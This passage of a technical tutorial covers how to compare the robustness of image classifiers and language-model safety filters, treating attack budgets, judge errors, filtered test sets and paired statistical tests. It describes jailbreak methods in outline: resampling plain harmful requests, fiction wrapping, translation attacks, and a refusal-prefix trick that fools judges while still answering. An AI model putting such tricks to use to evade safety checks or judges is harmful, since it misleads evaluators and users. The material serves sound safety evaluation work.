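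Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks beat repeating a plain request with no jailbreak. The large comparison mentioned above gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but gave the plain requests only one. With that one try, plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The model is also old, and the 83% doesn't show how current models would perform. But on any model, a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 tries of the plain request.

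Repeating the same prompt does not help an attacker if the safety classifier gives each prompt a fixed score. The attacker can still vary the spelling or wording each time, and if the classifier screens the model's answers, each new answer is another chance to get past it.

Papers also use terms for these measures inconsistently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals achieved by at least one jailbreak in a collection, and others for the success rate of the single best jailbreak. If three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the goals, the first figure is 100% and the second is 33%.

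### The same settings are not the same strength

Two tests can have the same goals, limits and number of tries, and one classifier can still face a much stronger attack than the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured how large such differences can be for gradient attacks on images by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine classifiers, five of them for CIFAR-10.

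Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the classifier's answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that uses one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. Limiting only the number of steps would have favoured attacks that restart several times or use extra passes within each step.

For each image, the researchers recorded the smallest change with which an attack fooled the classifier. From these records they drew a curve of accuracy against the size of change allowed. They then built a "best known attack" by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any of the attacks had found. An attack's score, which they call its optimality, depends on how close its curve comes to this one:

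$$\text{optimality}=\frac{a\,\varepsilon_0-S_{\text{attack}}}{a\,\varepsilon_0-S_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $a$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the size of change at which the best known attack reduces accuracy to zero, and each $S$ is the area under a curve up to that size. Suppose a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and the best known attack reduces its accuracy to zero at a change of 10 steps per pixel value. If the areas are 4 for the best known attack and 5 for the attack being tested, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4), or 80%. An attack that doesn't reduce accuracy at all in this range scores 0%.

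These scores come from three attacks in one software library, run with their default settings on two CIFAR-10 defences. Each attack limits how much it can change any pixel value.

| Attack | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| APGD | 97.6% | 95.8% |

FAB was nearly as good as the best known attack on the first defence but almost useless on the second, k-winners-take-all. It scored at least 96.6% on the other three CIFAR-10 classifiers, so a tester who had checked it on those would have had good reason to trust it, yet anyone comparing the two defences with FAB alone would have greatly overrated k-winners-take-all. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on the first defence instead, and using it alone would have led a tester to greatly overrate that defence. In both failures, the attack eventually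 fooled the classifier on nearly every image, but only with changes far larger than necessary.

Different versions of the same attack can differ just as much. On CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_1$ limit, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in a popular library. The library's version restarted its search five times instead of once, which used up the budget before it could look for smaller changes. On ImageNet, under the usual limit on each pixel value, another library's version scored 97% and the original 39.1%. Those two versions used different loss functions, and the example of the multiplied scores showed that the choice of loss function can stall an attack completely.

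Cinà and colleagues designed their benchmark to rank attacks, but a tester can also use its method to compare classifiers, judging each against the best known attack on it. No single attack matched the best known one on every classifier, so combining several is worthwhile. The best known attack is only the best of a fixed collection, though, and an attack designed for a particular defence may find smaller changes that fool the classifier.

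### Curves that cross

A comparison at one size of change can also mislead when the attacks are good. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained in different ways. They report error rates, which I have turned into accuracies here:

| Largest change to each pixel value | Adversarial training | Training with a robust loss |
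|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% |

Adversarial training does better at the smallest perturbation size and clearly worse at the other two, so the ranking reverses somewhere between 1/255 and 4/255. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 classifiers at sizes in this range. Of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one size. The networks and the attack in this study are old, and a stronger attack might change the size at which the ranking reverses.

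Crossings can be much more complicated than this. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two separate sets of sizes, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier does better at every size in the first set and the other does better at every size in the second. Testing at a few sizes therefore can't rule out a reversal at the sizes in between.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed plotting the whole curve instead of reporting one point. A curve can also show when a network fits its test too closely. Two of the networks that Risse and colleagues examined, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, had curves that bent at about the perturbation size used in training. This could mean that training had moved the networks' errors just past that size without making the networks much more robust to larger perturbations.

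When two curves cross, neither classifier is more robust in general. The tester has to choose a perturbation size that fits the threat model, preferably before she sees the results. The area under each curve doesn't show whether the curves cross. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the area also depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare classifiers whose clean accuracies differ.

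### Test sets built against one classifier

Giving every classifier the same inputs doesn't make the attacks equal if someone chose those inputs because one of the classifiers gets them wrong.

Take two classifiers that are each right on 800 of 1,000 photographs, and suppose that their mistakes are unrelated. A tester who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 photographs that the first one gets wrong. The first classifier now scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally accurate. Filtering with the second classifier would reverse the result. In general, the second classifier's score on the filtered set is

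$$P(\text{second is right}\mid\text{first is wrong}),$$

which depends heavily on how far the two share their mistakes. If they make exactly the same ones, both score 0%.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a well-known test set of this kind. The researchers downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. After a second filter for variety, they picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs fell to 8,925 after the first filter, 1,452 after the second, and 80 after the selection by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

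The filtering networks score 0% by construction. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained afresh scored 2.17%, and other networks did badly too:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, trained afresh | 2.17% |
| VGG16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

Ordinary networks are usually at least 90% accurate on standard ImageNet photographs of these classes. The low scores are good evidence that different networks share many weaknesses, which was the researchers' main point, but much weaker evidence about which network is more robust. AlexNet and ResNet-50 score almost the same here, although AlexNet is far less accurate on ordinary photographs.

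Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs all scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point accuracy rose steeply. On ImageNet-V2, whose makers did not filter the photographs against a classifier, scores followed a smooth trend. Taori and colleagues attribute the sharp bend on ImageNet-A to its filtering with ResNet-50. If a different network had been the filter, the bend would probably have appeared at a different accuracy.

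Language test sets have the same problem. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, described earlier, used a filtering procedure called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the chosen model's internal features, removes the questions that most of them get right, and repeats. When models were evaluated on a test filtered with their own pretrained base, all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

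Filtering also changed what the test measured. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, not far above the one third expected from guessing. Human annotators also disagreed most on the remaining questions. With the models' scores so close and so many answers debatable, a few questions could change the ranking.

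People who write questions to fool a particular model may introduce a similar bias. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, a test on the same task, writers tried to fool versions of RoBERTa-large. A separately trained RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is weaker because the study covered only two such collections and two of the models that writers had targeted.

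A test set of attacks built against one classifier measures only how well those attacks transfer to other classifiers. Anthropic's replay of bounty prompts against its improved classifiers had this weakness. Combining attacks built against several classifiers reduces the bias, but a classifier outside that group still has an advantage.

### Identical inputs or equally strong attacks

Testing classifiers on identical inputs takes few resources, is repeatable, and ensures that a difference in scores can't come from one classifier having received harder requests. It also suits some threat models. If most attackers copy published jailbreaks without knowing which filter they face, a fixed collection of those jailbreaks measures roughly what an operator needs to know, as long as nobody built the collection against one of the candidates or trained a candidate on it.

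Attack success rates on a fixed test set don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that using the same procedure twice is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. For example, the comparison can be invalid if a developer trained the newer of two models on the benchmark. Different procedures can also measure the same thing. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but both versions can use the same definition. By the same reasoning, attack success rates against two classifiers can be comparable even if the attacked inputs are entirely different, as long as both rates estimate the success of an attacker with the same knowledge, limits and budget who targets the classifier being tested.

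Making the attacks equally strong is the hard part. Equal computing time doesn't guarantee it, as FAB's results show, and neither do equal hours of human work. Attackers have had years to learn how to break familiar defences, whereas a new component may resist them only because nobody has studied it. MeanSparse, for example, led its rivals only until someone adapted an attack to it. An adaptive comparison can therefore favour the unfamiliar classifier, and readers can't check for this bias as easily as they can rerun a fixed test.

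The tester can reduce the bias in several ways. She can keep the goals, limits, number of tries and false-alarm rate the same while letting the attacked inputs differ. She can plant a known weakness in each classifier, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, and check that her attacks find it equally often in both. She can also keep attacking until extra effort gains little against either classifier, and try every successful input from one on the other. Trying these inputs takes little effort and sometimes finds failures that a direct attack missed, as it did for the network with the neural ODE block.

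To judge which classifier is more robust against attackers who target it, the adaptive result should count for more than the static one, even though it is harder to standardise. A GPT-OSS-20B operator who expects determined attackers should therefore reject BCT despite its better static scores, unless someone shows that the adaptive attacks were better suited to BCT than to the other training method.

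## Judge errors, sampling error and paired comparison

Two attack success rates can estimate comparable quantities and still differ for reasons unrelated to the classifiers' robustness. The judge may make more mistakes on one classifier's results than on the other's, or the test inputs may happen to favor one classifier. A larger test set reduces the second problem but not the first.

### When a test needs a judge

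Tests on images rarely need a judge. The allowed changes are usually small enough that a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a program can compare the classifier's answer with the known label. People need to check the pictures only when an attack changes them heavily, for example by adding fog or snow.

A program can also record whether a safety classifier flagged a message, but it is much harder to tell whether harmful text got through. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 encoded harmful requests to language models protected by a text filter. The filter blocked 28 to 30 of them, depending on the encoding. It always replies with the same sentence, so the researchers could count these blocks exactly. The models refused another 34 to 44, each time in different words, so the researchers needed a judge to recognise the refusals. They needed a second judge to decide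 which of the remaining answers were harmful.

People are too slow to read every answer in a large test, so most testers use a rule that matches refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the task, or a general language model with written instructions.

### How a judge's mistakes change the measured rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If attacks really succeed at a rate $\alpha$, then

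$$\text{expected measured rate}=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures are enough to work out the judge's error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
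| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes counted, out of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Failed attacks counted as successes, out of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 on each system. On A it mostly misses real successes, while on B it mostly invents them.

Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of Claude 2.1 in which two judges often mistook the model's distinctive way of staying safe for harmful behaviour. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

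### Correcting the rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can turn the formula round:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the gap disappears. The correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval.

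To use the formula, a tester needs people to label a sample of responses that includes real successes and real failures. She also needs a judge whose TPR is well above its FPR, because the formula divides any error in the estimates by TPR minus FPR. Suppose she runs 1,000 attacks on system B and estimates the judge's error rates from 100 real successes and 100 real failures. Her corrected figure of 50% then has a margin of error of about 10 points, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula. If people had labelled all 1,000 responses correctly, the margin would be about 3 points.

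She should also estimate the judge's error rates separately for each system, because correcting both with the same rates can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which judges marked two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's.

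Using separate error rates removed most of the bias in that case, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. With a judge this poor, the tester learns little from the formula and would do better to have people label more answers.

Some researchers use a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its claimed successes that are real. This corrects for false successes but not for missed ones. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so a figure from one system may be badly wrong for another. A judge with a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 16% has a precision of about 83% if 45% of attacks really succeed. Against a system where only 5% succeed, the same judge would report a success rate of about 20%, and multiplying by 83% would still give about 17%.

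False positives also build up when an attacker gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless answers as successes, and its mistakes are independent. If a tester collects 50 harmless answers to one request and counts the request as a success when the judge flags any of them, the chance of a false success is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The tester therefore has to check the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best answer.

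### How far judges disagree

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with people on 596 responses to harmful requests. Three people labelled each response, and Gao took the majority view. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general language models with a short set of instructions. By the human labels, about 45% of the responses were successful attacks. From Gao's figures we can work out what each judge would have reported:

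| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The same responses would therefore give a success rate of anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the instructions for the language models, so better instructions might have helped, and larger models might do better.

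Gao also added a refusal sentence to the start of answers that the judges had correctly labelled harmful. This changed the verdicts of the three language models in 39 to 88% of cases, but the trained classifier's in only 0.4%. A defence that teaches a model to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway could therefore get a lower attack success rate without preventing any harm. Gao did not rank any systems, so the study doesn't show whether using a different judge would change a ranking.

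In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a language model and reports how often each succeeds. They ran 25 kinds on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges, mostly simple rules, scored each response, and so did the language model Grok-4.1. Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses for 22 of the 25 kinds, and on more than half of responses for six of them.

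The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to find out whether Grok or Garak's judges were right more often. On the 22 unstable kinds of attack, Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first author's labels on 93% of 200 responses.

Erez and colleagues report that success rates could vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. They base this on how often Grok disagreed with the reference. This is a worst case because opposite errors cancel out, so a judge that wrongly adds ten successes and wrongly removes ten leaves the rate unchanged. They do not report whether the ranking of the three models changed.

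*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) does give the figures needed to check this. The researchers ran eight attacks on three language models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu was the most successful attack according to a rule that looked for refusal phrases (96.0%), but the least successful according to a language-model judge (2.7%). In one set of 50 responses that the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English.

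The order of the three models was much more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rates were:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Llama 2 ranked safest and Vicuna least safe under all three judges, but the order could change on single attacks. Against DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, Vicuna looked slightly weaker than Qwen3 under the phrase rule (78% against 72%) but clearly stronger under the language model (32% against 50%). Large differences between systems can therefore persist when the judge changes, but smaller differences, or those based on a single attack, may not.

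The same study shows how a judge's mistakes build up over many tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times, unchanged. The phrase rule found at least one success for every request, the language-model judge for 50% of requests, and a person reading informally for about 42%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. People labeled 6,642 responses from four models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did little better than guessing. However, the study included only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so these judges would be more accurate on all responses.

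Their evidence that a judge's errors vary with the system being judged is more useful for comparisons. On plain requests with no jailbreak, one judge was 45% accurate for one model and 58% for another. A majority vote among judges may not solve this, because Schwinn and colleagues found that judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of test inputs would give a slightly different result. If a classifier is robust on a share $p$ of $n$ independent inputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

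$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Intervals calculated in this way contain the true share in about 95% of repeated samples. Suppose classifier A is robust on 570 of 1,000 inputs and classifier B on 540. Their intervals are 53.9 to 60.1% and 50.9 to 57.1%. These overlap, and a test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.18. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the classifiers were really equal.)

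But that test does not account for the two classifiers being given the same inputs. Only inputs on which exactly one classifier is robust help to show which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the standard reference on such paired comparisons for language models.

McNemar's test uses only those inputs. If $b$ of them favour A and $c$ favour B, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

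The same scores of 570 and 540 can come from very different patterns:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both robust | 490 | 340 |
| Only A robust | 80 | 230 |
| Only B robust | 50 | 200 |
| Neither robust | 380 | 230 |
| McNemar's statistic | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| p-value | 0.009 | 0.15 |
| 95% interval for A's lead, in points | 0.8 to 5.2 | −1.1 to 7.1 |

If the classifiers were equally robust, each input on which they differ would be like a coin toss. In 130 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of about 11, so a lead of 30 is surprising. In 430 tosses, the standard deviation is about 21, and a lead of 30 is fairly common. A's lead of 30 is therefore good evidence that it is more robust on inputs like these when the classifiers differ on 130 inputs, but not when they differ on 430.

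The pattern also determines how many inputs a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points, a tester needs about 1,130 inputs if the classifiers differ on 13% of them, as in the first pattern, and about 3,750 if they differ on 43%.

An adaptive test can still be paired when the attacker alters each photograph or harmful request differently for each classifier, because the two classifiers' results on the same original input form a pair. Readers can't run McNemar's test from the two totals alone, so testers should also publish each classifier's result for each input.

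### Related prompts and random attacks

McNemar's test assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the first pattern are 100 harmful requests, each written in ten ways, and that all ten versions of a request always give the same result. The evidence then consists of eight requests that favour A and five that favour B. The statistic falls from 6.9 to 0.7 and the p-value rises from 0.009 to 0.41.

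Real rewordings usually fall between identical and independent. A common solution is to draw whole requests at random, with replacement, keeping all the versions of each one together, and then recalculate A's lead. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the lead varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for paraphrased questions. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would raise a p-value of 0.009 to 0.11 or more.

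Attacks are often random too. An image attack may start from a random point, and a language model that rewrites prompts will write different ones each time. If an attack succeeds on an input in half of its runs, two runs against the same classifier will disagree on that input half the time. Testers can measure this variation by running the whole attack several times with different random choices and checking how much the lead changes.

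The classifier may add randomness of its own. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) describes resending unattacked inputs, unchanged, to several systems to see how often the verdict changed. If a system changes its verdict on 8% of inputs when they are simply resent, an attack success rate of 5% is not evidence that the attack works.

### Many comparisons

A test at the usual 5% level will find a difference between two equal classifiers about one time in twenty. Ten classifiers make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally robust and the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 90%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

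In his comparison of ten safety classifiers, Young dealt with this by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Ten classifiers make 45 pairs, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.0011. The first pattern above, with a p-value of 0.009, would be convincing if A and B were the only classifiers in the study, but not if they were one of 45 pairs.

Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of any false finding. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to every pair, including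 those the researcher might prefer not to report.

None of these methods can correct for unreported comparisons. A developer who tries twenty attacks and publishes only the one on which her classifier leads has still made twenty comparisons.

### What a significant result covers

A p-value describes what would happen with more inputs drawn in the same way. In Young's study, Qwen3Guard-8B's overall lead over each of the nine other classifiers was significant after the correction, but it came only fifth on the new prompts. The significance test was still valid, because 90% of all the prompts came from public datasets and its result applied to similar mixtures.

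The ranking of models can also depend on where an attacker hides instructions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks (2026)* tested 13 language models in AgentDojo, first with attacks in the data that the models read and then with attacks in the schemas that describe their tools. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order (45%, with a 95% interval of 40 to 53%). If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect about half the pairs to change. Even a very precise ranking on the first kind of attack would therefore be little help in predicting the ranking on the second.

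More inputs can't make up for a weak attack either. Running AutoAttack on a million photographs would give a very precise estimate of accuracy under AutoAttack, but that estimate would still overstate MeanSparse's robustness.

### A full comparison

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to choose between two safety classifiers, Heron and Kestrel, that screen users' messages. (Both are invented, as are the results below.) The tester writes down the threat model and the analysis before she starts:

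- **Goal:** the attacker wants a detailed answer to a request that the company's rules forbid.
- **Knowledge:** he sees the chatbot's replies but not the classifier's scores or design.
- **Limits:** he may rewrite the request in any way, in English, and gets 20 tries.
- **Success:** at least one of the 20 replies contains the forbidden detail.
- **Main analysis:** one McNemar's test at the 5% level.

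She randomly samples 500 forbidden requests from the previous year's conversations, at most one per user, so that near-copies do not count several times. She sets each classifier's threshold to block 1% of the same 10,000 harmless messages and puts the same chatbot behind both.

The attacker is a language model that reads each reply and rewrites the request. It attacks each classifier separately. To check that it isn't much better at attacking one of them, she first makes a copy of each classifier that lets through anything written as a story. On 50 practice requests, the attacker finds this gap 47 times in the copy of Heron and 46 times in the copy of Kestrel.

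In the real test, a judge model reads every reply that gets past a classifier. People who don't know which classifier was in use then check all the replies that it flags. They confirm a success for 140 of the 500 requests with Heron and 185 with Kestrel:

| | Kestrel holds | Kestrel fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron holds** | 265 | 95 |
| **Heron fails** | 50 | 90 |

The attack success rates are 28% for Heron and 37% for Kestrel. The 95% interval for the difference between them is 4 to 14 points. McNemar's statistic is $(95-50)^2/145$, or 14.0, and the p-value is about 0.0002.

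The judge may have missed some successes, so for each classifier the tester randomly chooses 100 requests without a confirmed success and has people read all the replies. They find one missed success with Heron and two with Kestrel. Heron would lose its lead only if the judge had missed successes on at least 45 more requests with Heron than with Kestrel. That would be at least one in eight of Heron's remaining 360 requests, which is not plausible given that people found only one in the 100 they checked.

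She then runs the whole attack again with new random choices and gets 29% and 36%, so Heron's lead does not depend on one lucky run. When she looks at six topics separately, Kestrel does better on one, with a p-value of 0.03. With six tests the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.008, so she reports this as something to check with new requests.

She concludes that Heron stops this automated attacker more often than Kestrel does, given this chatbot, a 1% false-alarm rate, and 20 tries in English at requests like those from the previous year. If the company expects such attackers, it should choose Heron and plan for the 28% of requests on which the attacker still succeeds. She would need another test for attackers who write in other languages, have hundreds of tries or know how the classifiers work.
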